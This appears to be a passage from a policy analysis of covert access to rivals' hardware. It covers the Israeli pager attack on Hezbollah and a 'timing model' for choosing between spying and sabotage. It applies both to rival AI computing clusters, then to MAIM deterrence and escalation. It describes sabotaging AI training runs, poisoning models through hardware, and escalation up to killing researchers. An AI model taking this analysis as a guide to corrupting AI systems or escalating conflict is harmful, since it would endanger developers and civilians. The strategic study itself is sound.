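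Iran then sent equipment to examine the pagers. Israel bombed an X-ray machine while pretending to aim at a different target, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Censorship of Mossad Hezbollah pager mission lifted, new details revealed*. Israel later learned that somebody was already testing some of the pagers.

Netanyahu had described much of this in an April 2025 speech, printed in JNS's *Full remarks* (2025). He said that Israel had destroyed a scanner and killed its operator, and that Hezbollah had then sent three pagers to Iran. Two political enemies tell nearly the same story, which is somewhat reassuring, though both may have relied on the same Israeli intelligence.

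In the timing model, the owner of a secret access estimates its persistence, the chance of keeping it while it is unused, but here Israel was raising that chance by force. It had to disguise each attack, because openly killing the one man who distrusted the pagers would have suggested that he was right.

It was still not certain that Hezbollah would discover the sabotage. Israeli officials told The Washington Post that they believed Hezbollah had taken some pagers apart, and perhaps X-rayed them, without finding the explosives. The Jerusalem Post's sources mention earlier scares, which had all passed. A state that attacks at the first sign of suspicion may give up access it would otherwise have kept.

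### Five days in September

Netanyahu met his intelligence advisers on 12 September to discuss action against Hezbollah. Most of Israel's senior elected officials learned about the pagers only that day. The intelligence officials warned that the growing crisis in southern Lebanon made it more likely that Hezbollah would find the explosives.

Everyone agreed that the pagers could do great damage, but Hezbollah's surviving leaders might answer with a huge missile attack, and Iran might join in. Senior army officers warned of full-scale war while Israeli troops were still fighting in Gaza. Mossad saw a chance to end the stalemate in the north with "something more intense".

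The final meeting took place on Saturday 14 September. According to Israel Hayom's *'You can't win wars with toys'* (2025), whose headline quotes the head of the army, Herzi Halevi, Barnea argued for the attack while Halevi and Gallant opposed it. People close to Halevi replied that he had supported carrying out the operation at the right time and in coordination with other military action. Barnea's speech supports the report of a split, since he said Netanyahu had decided against the prevailing view. Halevi had worked on the radios as head of military intelligence ten years earlier, so he did not oppose the basic idea.

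Mossad and the army faced different losses. If Hezbollah found the explosives, Mossad would lose the pagers whether or not it had used them. The army would have to fight any war that followed. In 2008 the NSA had also been more willing than the CIA to attack an extremist forum that wasn't the NSA's own.

In the timing model, an owner who expects the secret to be discovered soon should act at lower stakes. Suppose the pagers collect nothing, using them is certain to end the access, and a die roll again sets the stakes each period. As before, a gain loses a tenth of its value for each period of delay (w = 0.9). An owner with a 95 per cent chance of keeping the secret for another period should wait for a 4 or higher, but if that chance falls to 10 per cent, the owner should act on any roll.

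That example assumes that using the access always brings some benefit. If the attack would start a war that harmed Israel more than it helped, the right response was to let Hezbollah find the pagers. Mossad could not recover the years it had spent on them either way, so those years were no reason to attack. The army's objection was about the war, so the fear of discovery did not answer it. In a crisis over AI, a state could face the same pressure to use its access before losing it.

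On 25 August Israel had destroyed most of the rockets and drones that Hezbollah was about to launch, along with thousands of others. After that, Netanyahu had begun to think that a first strike might greatly reduce the 5,000 to 10,000 Israeli deaths or injuries he had expected from an all-out war. Israel now expected to gain more from using its secret access, which was also less likely to stay secret.

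### Did the fear of discovery decide it?

In the interview published in Ynet's *New details reveal how Israel protected Hezbollah pager operation after suspicions emerged* (2026), Gallant says that Israel acted "for lack of a choice". The Jerusalem Post disputes this, citing sources who say that Netanyahu had already decided on a major strike by 12 September, before any new danger of exposure, and that the danger brought the attack forward by a week or two at most. Netanyahu says the attack was brought forward by about three weeks, from the planned start of the Lebanon campaign in October.

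The Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised* reports the New York Times's finding that Israel detonated the pagers six days after learning that Hezbollah was sending some to Iran. Israel would therefore have learned this on 11 September, the day before Netanyahu's meeting and earlier than The Jerusalem Post's sources say. But Netanyahu says nobody told him for several days and that he was furious when he found out, so he could have decided on the 12th to attack without knowing about the pagers in Iran.

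Most likely, Israel was already heading for war with Hezbollah and the fear of discovery set the date. Israel had been moving forces north for weeks, and Netanyahu and Gallant had both publicly made the return of northern residents a main aim of the war.

The three weeks still mattered because the army had meant to use them to prepare. Netanyahu says that a few days after the explosions, the army offered him three options, one of which was to do nothing and see what effect the explosions had. Israel had apparently started a campaign without deciding on its next step, which supports Gallant's complaint that the attacks were "a series of disconnected events".

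The rush also affected the radios, although the two operations had begun years apart. Once the pagers had exploded, Hezbollah was bound to distrust its other equipment, so Israel had to use the radios almost immediately or lose the chance. Gallant says the radios were meant to be the main strike. The Jerusalem Post reports that Mossad had made them its second choice some three years before October 2023. On either account, Israel used them at a poor moment, when most of them were apparently in warehouses.

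### Keeping Washington out

Some participants in the Israeli discussions wanted to tell the Americans beforehand. Netanyahu refused and later joked that the plan would have ended up in The New York Times. On 17 September, Gallant telephoned the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, to say that Israel was about to use a "special capability" in Lebanon. Dan Shapiro, a Pentagon official, recalled that the call confused the Americans and that they saw the explosions on television less than half an hour later.

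Netanyahu may also have kept silent because the United States had opposed an attack in October 2023 and would probably have objected again. American diplomats were pressing Nasrallah to accept a ceasefire with Israel separate from any deal over Gaza. He was refusing, so the talks might have failed anyway, but the attack put them at risk without giving Washington a say. With Flame, too, one ally's decision had consequences for the other.

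### The dead and wounded

Lebanon's health ministry first counted 12 people killed by the pagers, including two children. By the end of that week, it had counted 37 dead over the two days of attacks. Later press totals vary. Israel Hayom's *Inside Mossad's decade-long deception* gives about 30 dead and 3,000 wounded. *Netanyahu Acknowledges Responsibility for Hezbollah Pager Blasts* (Benson, 2024) gives 42 dead and about 3,500 injured. Cregor cites an Israeli media estimate of at least 59 dead and 4,500 injured. Later deaths among the wounded may explain part of the increase, but not the figure of about 30, which is below the ministry's earlier count.

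These totals do not separate fighters from civilians. According to the book extract, the pagers killed between two and four children and hurt some other civilians, while The Washington Post calls the number of civilian casualties unknown. Superville (2024) reports in *Former agents explain how Israel got its exploding pager plan to work* that some of the radios exploded at funerals for people the pagers had killed.

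One of the two former Mossad agents in that report, who used the name Gabriel, said that Israel cared more about sending a message than about killing. He said that Hezbollah has to spend money and effort on a wounded fighter, and that people without hands or eyes would be "living proof" of Israeli superiority. Some of The Jerusalem Post's sources disputed that killing mattered less, because the radios could kill.

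### The law on booby-traps

Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, condemned the attacks that week. He argued that Israel had violated international law by striking thousands of people at once without knowing who held each device, where they were or who was beside them. Lebanon has filed several complaints with the UN, according to L'Orient Today.

Critics rely partly on a 1996 protocol on mines and booby-traps, which binds Israel. It forbids the use of booby-traps and similar devices that look like "apparently harmless portable objects" if they are specifically designed and built to contain explosives. A pager is portable and looks harmless, so the dispute is largely about whether these pagers were designed to contain explosives. A defender could say that Mossad added explosives to ordinary working pagers, and one account of the former agents' interview says that it modified commercial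 ones. But The Washington Post reports that Mossad designed the devices and had them assembled in Israel, which would bring them much closer to what the protocol forbids.

A separate rule requires an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians. Hezbollah is also a political party, and its members who do not fight are generally civilians under the laws of war. Netanyahu says the people who received pagers were usually in "command-and-control positions". The Washington Post describes them as mid-level fighters and support staff, and says most of the casualties were "rear-echelon figures".

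The law also forbids attacks that the attacker expects to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage. The former agents say that Mossad repeatedly tested the pagers to make sure they would hurt only the user. That is a serious point in Israel's favour, and the bombs it dropped on Lebanon in the following weeks were far more dangerous to bystanders. But no test could show who would be holding a particular pager when it exploded. According to the book extract, Mossad could not monitor the attack remotely and relied on news reports to learn whether it had worked.

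Israeli President Isaac Herzog initially rejected "any connection" to the attacks, and Netanyahu acknowledged responsibility only in November. When an interviewer asked about Israel's moral reputation, Gabriel replied, "First, you defend your people, then you worry about reputation." His reply doesn't address the protocol. Its booby-trap rule is the hardest for Israel to answer, because it can apply even if every person holding a pager was a fighter.

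Türk also said that violence intended to spread terror among civilians is a war crime. The other former agent, Michael, recalled that people in Lebanon were afraid to switch on their air conditioners the next day. Asked whether Israel had intended this, he said, "We want them to feel vulnerable". He may have meant Hezbollah rather than the public, but his answer does not help Israel's case.

### From the pagers to war

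Hezbollah's commanders could no longer trust their equipment. According to The Jerusalem Post, this forced Ibrahim Aqil, the group's special forces commander, to meet his senior officers in person to plan a response. A few days after the explosions, Israel bombed the meeting and killed Aqil and at least 13 others. This is the clearest case of the devices leading directly to a later Israeli success.

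Israel then attacked the homes where Hezbollah kept many of its missiles. Netanyahu claims that the air force destroyed most of the group's main weapons in six or seven hours. Israel must have collected the intelligence for these strikes over a long period, and its raids on 25 August had already shown that it could destroy rockets before Hezbollah launched them. The pagers may have made Hezbollah slower to respond, but Israel did not need them to find the missiles.

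On 27 September Israel bombed Nasrallah's bunker in Beirut and killed him. Mossad had known his whereabouts for years but held back because it expected his death to bring all-out war. Gallant had proposed killing him in October 2023, and Israeli leaders were debating it again before the pagers exploded. Israel was therefore already able to kill Nasrallah before the explosions, which seem to have made its leaders more willing to do it because Hezbollah now looked weak.

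Iran fired around 180 missiles at Israel on 1 October in retaliation for the attacks on Hezbollah's leaders. The army's warning had been partly right, since Israel faced a full war with Hezbollah and a direct attack by Iran, but Hezbollah never managed the devastating barrage that the officers had feared. Israeli air strikes killed thousands of people in Lebanon before a ceasefire in November.

Accepting an award for the operation, Barnea described "a clear line" from the pagers to Nasrallah's death and the ceasefire. If Israel was going to attack in October anyway, much of what followed would probably have happened without the devices, perhaps more slowly and with greater Israeli losses. But the devices wounded thousands of Hezbollah's members in two days and left the rest afraid to communicate, damage that would have been hard to inflict with air strikes.

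The attack ended whatever Israel was still learning from the radios. The loss seems to have been small. Israel found both Aqil and Nasrallah within ten days, so it must have had other sources.

The blow did not finish Hezbollah. In October 2026, Naharnet reported that Netanyahu was promising to eradicate the group within the next two years.

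## Access to a rival's AI computing cluster

There is no public evidence that any state has sabotaged a rival's AI training through its hardware, and press reports from 2026 do not appear to include a case. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Nobody publicly explained Fast16, malware that falsified engineering simulations, until about 20 years after it was compiled. An AI company that lost a training run to sabotage might also mistake it for an ordinary fault, or might prefer not to tell its investors.

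*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes a report by the security firm Eclypsium, which warns that hackers could corrupt a model's answers through its hardware. The report deals mainly with models already in use, not with sabotage of their training. As a security firm, Eclypsium also benefits when customers worry about such attacks.

Warwick (2026) reports in *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers* that Iran's security chief openly threatened to strike AI data centres if the country's war with the United States resumed. Such an attack would need no secret access, and everyone would know it had happened.

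### What an access could reveal

A government that could secretly read data from a rival's cluster could tell whether the cluster was training a new model, running small experiments or answering questions from users of older models. The building looks much the same from outside in each case. If most of the chips moved to a single long job, for instance, the rival would probably be training a major new model.

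The government could also work out how much computation the model was getting. The total for a training run is

C = N × r × u × t

where N is the number of chips, r is each chip's top speed, u is the share of that speed the run actually achieves, and t is how long the run lasts. The research group Epoch AI has estimated the first two for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site has the capacity of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second.

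Suppose Huawei trained one model on the whole site. An outsider might guess only that u was between 10 and 50 per cent and that the run lasted between 30 and 120 days. The total could then be from 4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁶ operations, a twentyfold range. Someone with access to the equipment could measure u and t directly and remove most of the uncertainty.

Even an exact figure for total computation only roughly predicts how good the model will be, because better algorithms, such as DeepSeek's, let a developer achieve more with the same amount.

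| What the access shows | What it suggests about progress | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the cluster | The largest run the rival could attempt there | The rival may rent the chips out, or train elsewhere |
| Share of chips on one job | Whether a major run is under way | The job may be a large experiment |
| Start and length of a run | When a new model might appear | The company may delay the release for months |
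| Repeated stops and restarts | Trouble with the equipment or the model's design | Large clusters have faults all the time |
| The finished model | What the rival can do, by direct test | The developers may still be improving it |

A copy of the model is the most valuable thing a spying government can take, because the government can test the model instead of guessing from the machines' activity, and can also use it. A state that could regularly copy its rival's newest models would have an unusually strong reason not to sabotage them, since sabotage would slow work that also benefited it.

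Other facts are less conclusive, even for people the developer invites in. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so published reports omit much of what a foreign government would want to know. But METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were still significantly uncertain about how to combine it. A spy watching the chips would see much less than METR did and could not ask the company's staff to explain it.

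### Satellites, informants and published models

Governments can learn a good deal about a rival's AI work from sources other than its hardware. In the timing model, the value of collection (c) should therefore include only what access to the hardware adds.

Satellite images show a computing cluster's size well. Epoch AI's analysts judged that the first AI building at Horinger was working in June 2025, partly because its cooling fans appeared as coloured smears, as moving objects do in such images. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above that building and a crane still standing over another. By 12 May the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside, and in August a third building was running. Estimated capacity grew from 19,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents in just over five months.

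Epoch AI combines such images with permits, company statements and models of cooling equipment. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images as an independent check because permits and company publications are not reliable enough on their own. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its data covered 86 sites by September 2026, with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing. A government with its own satellites could presumably cover more.

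The images show much less about what the chips are doing. Even in an open society, use can be uncertain. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google's DeepMind laboratory as a "speculative" user of a site in Nebraska. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using its computing without better information, and proposes requiring suppliers to identify their customers. The images also give only a rough idea of timing. The published observations of Horinger's second building are 68 days apart, so they could not show that sabotage had delayed a training run by ten days.

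An informant can explain how a rival uses a computing cluster that satellites can only photograph. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, discussed the company's computing and how it trains its models. It also examines whether Meituan, another Chinese company, could have trained a very large model on 50,000 Chinese chips, as it claims. A satellite image might confirm that a cluster of that size existed, but only someone who knew the project, or data from the machines, could show what Meituan had trained on it.

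Employees can also steal designs. American prosecutors accused a former Google engineer of copying more than 1,000 confidential files while secretly working for two Chinese companies. According to The Cipher Brief, the files were thought to include chip specifications and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. An intruder watching the cluster might never see such documents. But informants exaggerate, misunderstand and get caught. A company that suspects sabotage will also probably investigate its staff as well as its machines.

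Published models are the easiest source to use, since anyone can test them. METR does so by measuring a model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the most common version as the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The measure gives a foreign government a fair idea of what a company could do when it finished that model, but it doesn't cover models the company has kept to itself, which a rival would most want to know about.

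Sabotage may end a government's access to a rival's hardware, but satellites and published models will still provide information. A government that mainly wants to know how large the rival's clusters are could therefore give up its access without losing much. It has far more to lose if it wants early warning of a secret training run.

### What sabotage could cost the rival

Delay is the simplest effect. If a cluster works more slowly or the developers have to repeat part of a training run, the model is finished later. The developers may be able to move the work to another cluster, but that would delay the work planned for that cluster instead.

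Sabotage also wastes computation. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Horinger at $6.4 billion. If Huawei spread that evenly over five years, each day would cost about $3.5 million, so ten wasted days would cost about $35 million, before electricity and salaries. That is only about half a per cent of the site's capital cost. The lost time would probably matter more than the money to a company racing its competitors.

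The developers might instead keep to their schedule and accept a weaker model. Losing 10 per cent of a training run's computation does not necessarily make the model 10 per cent worse, and people outside the company might not notice the difference. Corrupted results like those Fast16 produced could do more damage. But AI developers, unlike engineers in a secret weapons programme, can test a model during training and compare it with earlier ones, so they would probably notice a large loss of ability even if they misjudged the cause.

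Sabotage could do the most lasting harm if it were discovered, because the developers would no longer trust their equipment. They might inspect thousands of units, repeat earlier work or change suppliers. Switching from Western to Chinese chips would make the same training more expensive for Chinese developers. Epoch AI expects them to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years because the software for Chinese ones is "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". But the switch would also bring Chinese chip makers customers and the money to improve their products, so the sabotage might slow China for a year or two and strengthen it afterwards.

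### Ten days against months of lost visibility

As a hypothetical example, suppose hidden sabotage cuts a cluster's speed by 10 per cent. A training run that should take 90 days would then take 100 days (90/0.9).

To judge what ten days are worth, one needs a rate of progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly 110 days. If the rival's capability grows at the same rate, ten days of growth come to

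2^(10/110) − 1 ≈ 6.5%

The best public models could then do tasks that take people up to 27 hours. Another ten days at this rate would raise that to nearly 29 hours.

If the rival discovers the sabotage and replaces the equipment, and the saboteur needs six months to find another way in, the rival's capability will more than triple in that time at METR's rate. The saboteur's government would expect some growth, so it would mainly lose precision in its estimate. If it thinks capability doubles every three to five months, then after six months it must allow for capability being 2.3 to 4 times its earlier level. The highest estimate is 74 per cent above the lowest. After three months the gap would be 32 per cent.

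On these numbers, the government has slowed its rival by 6.5 per cent but made its own estimate of the rival's progress far less certain. That is a bad trade if it needs the estimate to decide how hard to compete or whether to take a more serious step.

If nobody notices the slowdown, the rival would fall about 36 days behind over a year, assuming its progress depended entirely on that cluster. That delay is equivalent to about 26 per cent of growth, and the saboteur could keep spying. Disguised sabotage had the same advantage in the timing model.

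The most serious problem with the comparison is that a delay differs from an uncertainty, even if both can be written as percentages. A delay hurts the rival directly, whereas better information helps a government only if the government uses it to make a better decision. Other sources would also narrow the 74 per cent. Ten days might matter a great deal if two states were about to finish at the same time, although a government would need good intelligence to know the race was that close.

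Training is also only part of AI progress. Developers could use the extra ten days to test ideas for their next model, and might still release the current one on schedule. The rate is based on the best public models from all companies combined, so it may not apply to any single rival.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. An error of that size would put the value of ten days between 5.9 and 7.3 per cent, so this part of the example is fairly reliable. The exact horizons are much less reliable, because a systematic error in the figures for how long people need for the tasks could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In January, METR (2026) said it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks then in its tests and had estimated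 the rest.

Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Ten days' growth may therefore be a much larger achievement at one stage than at another.

The tasks METR uses also suit the models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's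 own figure and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the estimates predicted. If Naam is right, ten days are worth less than 6.5 per cent. But the rival would also change less during six months of blindness, so both sides of the comparison would shrink.

### Clusters that outgrow the access

Intelligence about AI goes out of date much faster than the secrets in most of the earlier cases. A description of the plant at Natanz could stay useful for years if Iran did not change the equipment. Horinger, by contrast, more than quadrupled in size between March and August 2026. A government that lost access in March and relied on its old notes would have badly underestimated its size by the autumn. This makes continued access more valuable.

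Access also loses value as the rival adds computing capacity. An intelligence service that could read from all the equipment in Horinger's first building, but nothing else, would have had access to the site's entire AI capacity in March and less than a quarter of it in August. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at a single site was doubling every seven months. If that continues, today's largest cluster will have a quarter of the capacity of the largest one 14 months from now. By then, the older cluster's owner may have moved the most important training runs elsewhere and replaced the older chips.

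In the timing model, rapid replacement lowers persistence (P), the chance that access lasts another period. Suppose each period is a month, sabotage is certain to end the access, and a gain loses 1 per cent of its value for each month of delay. If P is 95 per cent, sabotage must be worth about 17 months of intelligence to be the better choice. If rapid replacement cuts P to 90 per cent, sabotage must be worth only about nine months of intelligence.

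Fast progress favours listening because it makes each month of intelligence more valuable, but fast replacement of hardware favours sabotage because sabotage then sacrifices fewer months of it. The second effect could easily be stronger when access depends on particular chips. Access through a supplier that keeps selling the rival new equipment would be more like Crypto AG's, since each order would renew it.

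### Faults that hide the sabotage and its results

Chips in large clusters often fail without sabotage. If each chip failed on average once in five years, a cluster of 80,000 would lose about 44 chips every day. Technicians could not treat every failure as a possible attack, so a saboteur who caused a few more might go unnoticed. Iran's unreliable centrifuges gave the early version of Stuxnet similar cover.

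The same faults make it hard for the saboteur to tell whether the sabotage worked. Suppose one normal run in ten takes 100 days or more, while half of successfully sabotaged runs do. A saboteur who gave the sabotage an even chance of working should be about 83 per cent confident that it did after seeing a run last that long. Developers who saw the same delay, but had put the chance of sabotage at only 2 per cent, should raise their estimate to about 9 per cent.

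The saboteur has that advantage only if it can see how long the run took. If the sabotage ended its access, it would have to wait for the model's release and guess from the date, which a company can postpone for many reasons. No international inspectors keep cameras in AI clusters the way they did at Natanz.

As with Fast16, the saboteur's own analysts could mistake the failures for the rival's incompetence if nobody told them about the sabotage. The rival could then surprise them by finding one faulty component.

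### Smuggled chips and unknown buyers

Interdiction is harder when an intelligence service cannot tell who the final user will be, and AI chips may change hands several times after the first sale. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California had Chinese owners. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) adds that some of these companies had leased or resold chips to firms in Southeast Asia. A chip's owner, the company operating it and the developers training a model on it may be in three different countries.

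The trade is partly illegal. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and the research organisation C4ADS (2026) traced three routes around the rules:

- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in the six months or so after July 2025. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.
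- Between 2023 and 2025, traders diverted 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.
- Megaspeed, a Singapore-registered company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, has owners who may have ties to China.

The first two totals are far smaller than the $6.4 billion cost of Horinger. C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the trade, since they include only chips that appear in public documents. The Megaspeed figure is much larger, but it covers everything the company imported, and C4ADS does not say that all of it went to China.

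American criminal cases give details of how chips are allegedly smuggled to China. Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2024 a marketing executive from New York allegedly looked for partners to help move chips to China and called the business "lucrative". According to The Wire China, investigators allege that workers in warehouses around New York City opened shipments and put a false company name on the Nvidia chips inside. In November 2026, Haslam reported in *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* that equipment containing Nvidia's Blackwell chips had turned up in a Chinese data centre despite the American ban.

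China's Ministry of State Security has set up a working group under its own minister, according to a New York Times report summarised in Nagaland Post's *China’s spy agency made AI chips priority* (2026). The group's tasks reportedly include helping Chinese companies obtain and smuggle advanced chips, and gathering intelligence on the industry's supply chains. The report relies on current and former officials from Asia, the United States and Europe, some of whom work for China's rivals.

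American officials have separately alleged that a Chinese businesswoman worked with the ministry to spy on Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang. China calls the allegations "pure fabrication", and Nvidia's board says it has no reason to believe company secrets were compromised. CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026) warns that an attempted intelligence operation would not by itself prove that anyone had stolen technology or evaded export controls.

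The warehouse workers allegedly changed the labels, which is fraud but does not affect how a chip works, and none of this reporting says that anybody altered the chips themselves. The reports do show that both governments are fighting over the supply routes, and that the chips can pass through people who open the boxes and lie about the contents. A Chinese developer who buys these chips has some reason to doubt them even if nobody has tampered with them, and cannot easily ask Nvidia to inspect a chip that the developer was not supposed to have.

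The confusion would also cause trouble for a service that did alter chips. A dealer might sell chips meant for a military laboratory in China to a university in a friendly country or a company in the service's own country, and the sabotage would then damage the wrong project. If the service discovered the mistake in time, it would have to either warn the buyer and risk exposing the operation, or let the buyer train its models on compromised equipment.

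## Sabotage, warning and escalation between AI powers

A saboteur must also consider what the rival's government will do next. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the prospect of sabotage could keep AI powers at peace. They expected great powers to sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. A state that had it alone might be able to disarm everyone else, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. A government that expected sabotage would therefore not race to build superintelligence. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

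Their paper describes a ladder of measures. Intelligence agencies begin with espionage to learn what the rival is building, then move on to covert sabotage, in which hackers or blackmailed insiders might spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, the state attacks openly, first through computer networks and finally with weapons. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds the assassination of leading researchers and, at the top of the ladder, nuclear explosions high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across the continent.

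MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state acts before its rival can use AI against anyone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this approach with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

The escalation ladder is flawed because its first two steps, spying and sabotage, may depend on the same compromised machine. If a government spoils a training run and the rival finds the implant, the government loses its view of the project just when it needs to see whether the sabotage worked and decide whether to go further.

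### What each side would have to see

*Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. One is that the deterring state can monitor the red line, the act that would provoke that state to respond.

Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, doubts that states could reliably judge a rival's AI progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, conclude that it was pulling ahead and prompt a needless attack. Or they might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing while China won. Arnold also expects a state that fears sabotage to spread false information to make its progress look slower.

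Arnold thinks American laboratories are easier to spy on than Chinese ones because their security is lax, while leading Chinese firms work closely with a government that has few limits on domestic surveillance. If so, the United States would find it harder than China would to replace secret access that had been exposed.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied in the same publication, which Hendrycks edits. They agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. This is only partly convincing, because although a government with no doctrine of sabotage could also misread a rival's cluster, the doctrine provides a violent way to act on the mistake. The sabotage may also remove the source of intelligence that could have corrected it.

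They also propose a specific red line, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. In MIRI's critique, David Abecassis objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections have it taking months or years.

Even months could be too little time for a state that has not prepared. The Russian operations in Ukraine that Maschmeyer studied took between three and 31 months. A state that wanted to stop a recursion would probably need to have its access in place beforehand, and not to have lost it by using it for an earlier warning.

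A spy with access to a rival's machines might also find a recursion hard to recognise. Even METR, with Anthropic's help, was unsure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A spy might see only that many AI systems were running experiments, which they also do when there is no recursion.

### What a blinded government might assume

The rival can also end the access by finding and disabling the intruder's tools. *Burned and Blinded* (Work, 2022) examines American operations that use hacking to degrade an adversary's own hacking capabilities. It draws parallels with strategic early warning and argues that some successful operations could be destabilising in a crisis because the adversary loses intelligence.

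If a nuclear power's warning satellites stop working during a confrontation, its leaders can't be sure whether the satellites have failed or an enemy has blinded them before a strike. A government would face similar uncertainty if all its implants in a rival's computing clusters stopped reporting in the same week. The rival might have replaced old equipment, or it might be hiding a final push towards superintelligence. If the government had lost access through its own sabotage, it would know why, but it would also have given the rival a reason to speed up its work and conceal it.

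How a government acts after losing its secret access depends on how likely it already thought its rival was to be close to success. Suppose an attack would certainly work and would do the government 30 per cent as much harm as the rival's dominance would. It should then attack if it thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that the rival is close. Suppose also that secret access raises an alarm nine times in ten when the rival is close, and one time in ten when it isn't.

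| | Quiet year | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the rival is close, before any report | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of an attack, with the access | 18% | 42% |
| Chance of a needless attack, with the access | 9% | 6% |
| Chance of an attack, without the access | 0% | 100% |
| Chance of a needless attack, without the access | 0% | 60% |

In the quiet year, the blinded government does nothing, because it always puts the chance that its rival is close to a breakthrough below 30 per cent. It avoids needless attacks but would also miss a real breakthrough. In the crisis it always attacks, and in six cases out of ten the rival is not close. Sabotage that seems low-risk in a quiet year can therefore prove very harmful if a crisis begins before the saboteur has regained access to the rival's hardware.

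For now, the quiet year may be the better description. In early 2026, Mazarr, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to expect a sudden strategic defeat. He added that this could change if a single decisive threshold appeared.

Covert sabotage can also mislead its victim about its own strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states may each think they would win a war. Secret cyberattacks make this worse, because a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy has already compromised its systems. If a saboteur had secretly weakened a state's military AI, that state would still bargain as though it were strong, and the saboteur,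 knowing it was weaker, would refuse to give way.

### A warning that nobody receives

Hendrycks and Khoja say that if other communication fails, a state can use early sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line. Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before a war. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay presenting MAIM, says that the United States "must make clear" that destabilising AI projects will provoke retaliation.

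Sabotage that looks like a fault can't serve as a warning, because engineers who blame a bad component will replace it and carry on, as Fast16's victims may have done when they changed their software. The rival has to recognise the sabotage, and once it does, it will search for the way in.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not require the rival to know who was responsible, because the risk of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who is behind it. They may be right about deterrence, but anonymity doesn't preserve the attacker's secret access. A victim that recognises an attack will start the same search whether or not a government admits to it.

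The timing model gives a rough estimate of how much the warning must be worth to make open sabotage the better choice. In the example of disguised sabotage, a period's intelligence was worth 3 and the access was worth 12.10. At stakes of 6, disguised sabotage yields a quarter of the 6, plus the period's intelligence and an access that will probably survive, for a total of about 12.7. Open sabotage yields only the full 6 if it is certain to end the access. The warning would therefore have to be worth at least 6.7, or more than two periods of intelligence. It could be worth far more than that if it stopped a race, but it would be worth nothing if the rival ignored it.

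A state with several secret ways into a rival's hardware could sacrifice the least useful one as a warning and keep the others to watch the response. It would have to be sure that the search for one implant would not uncover the rest, which is doubtful if they share a supplier or a design.

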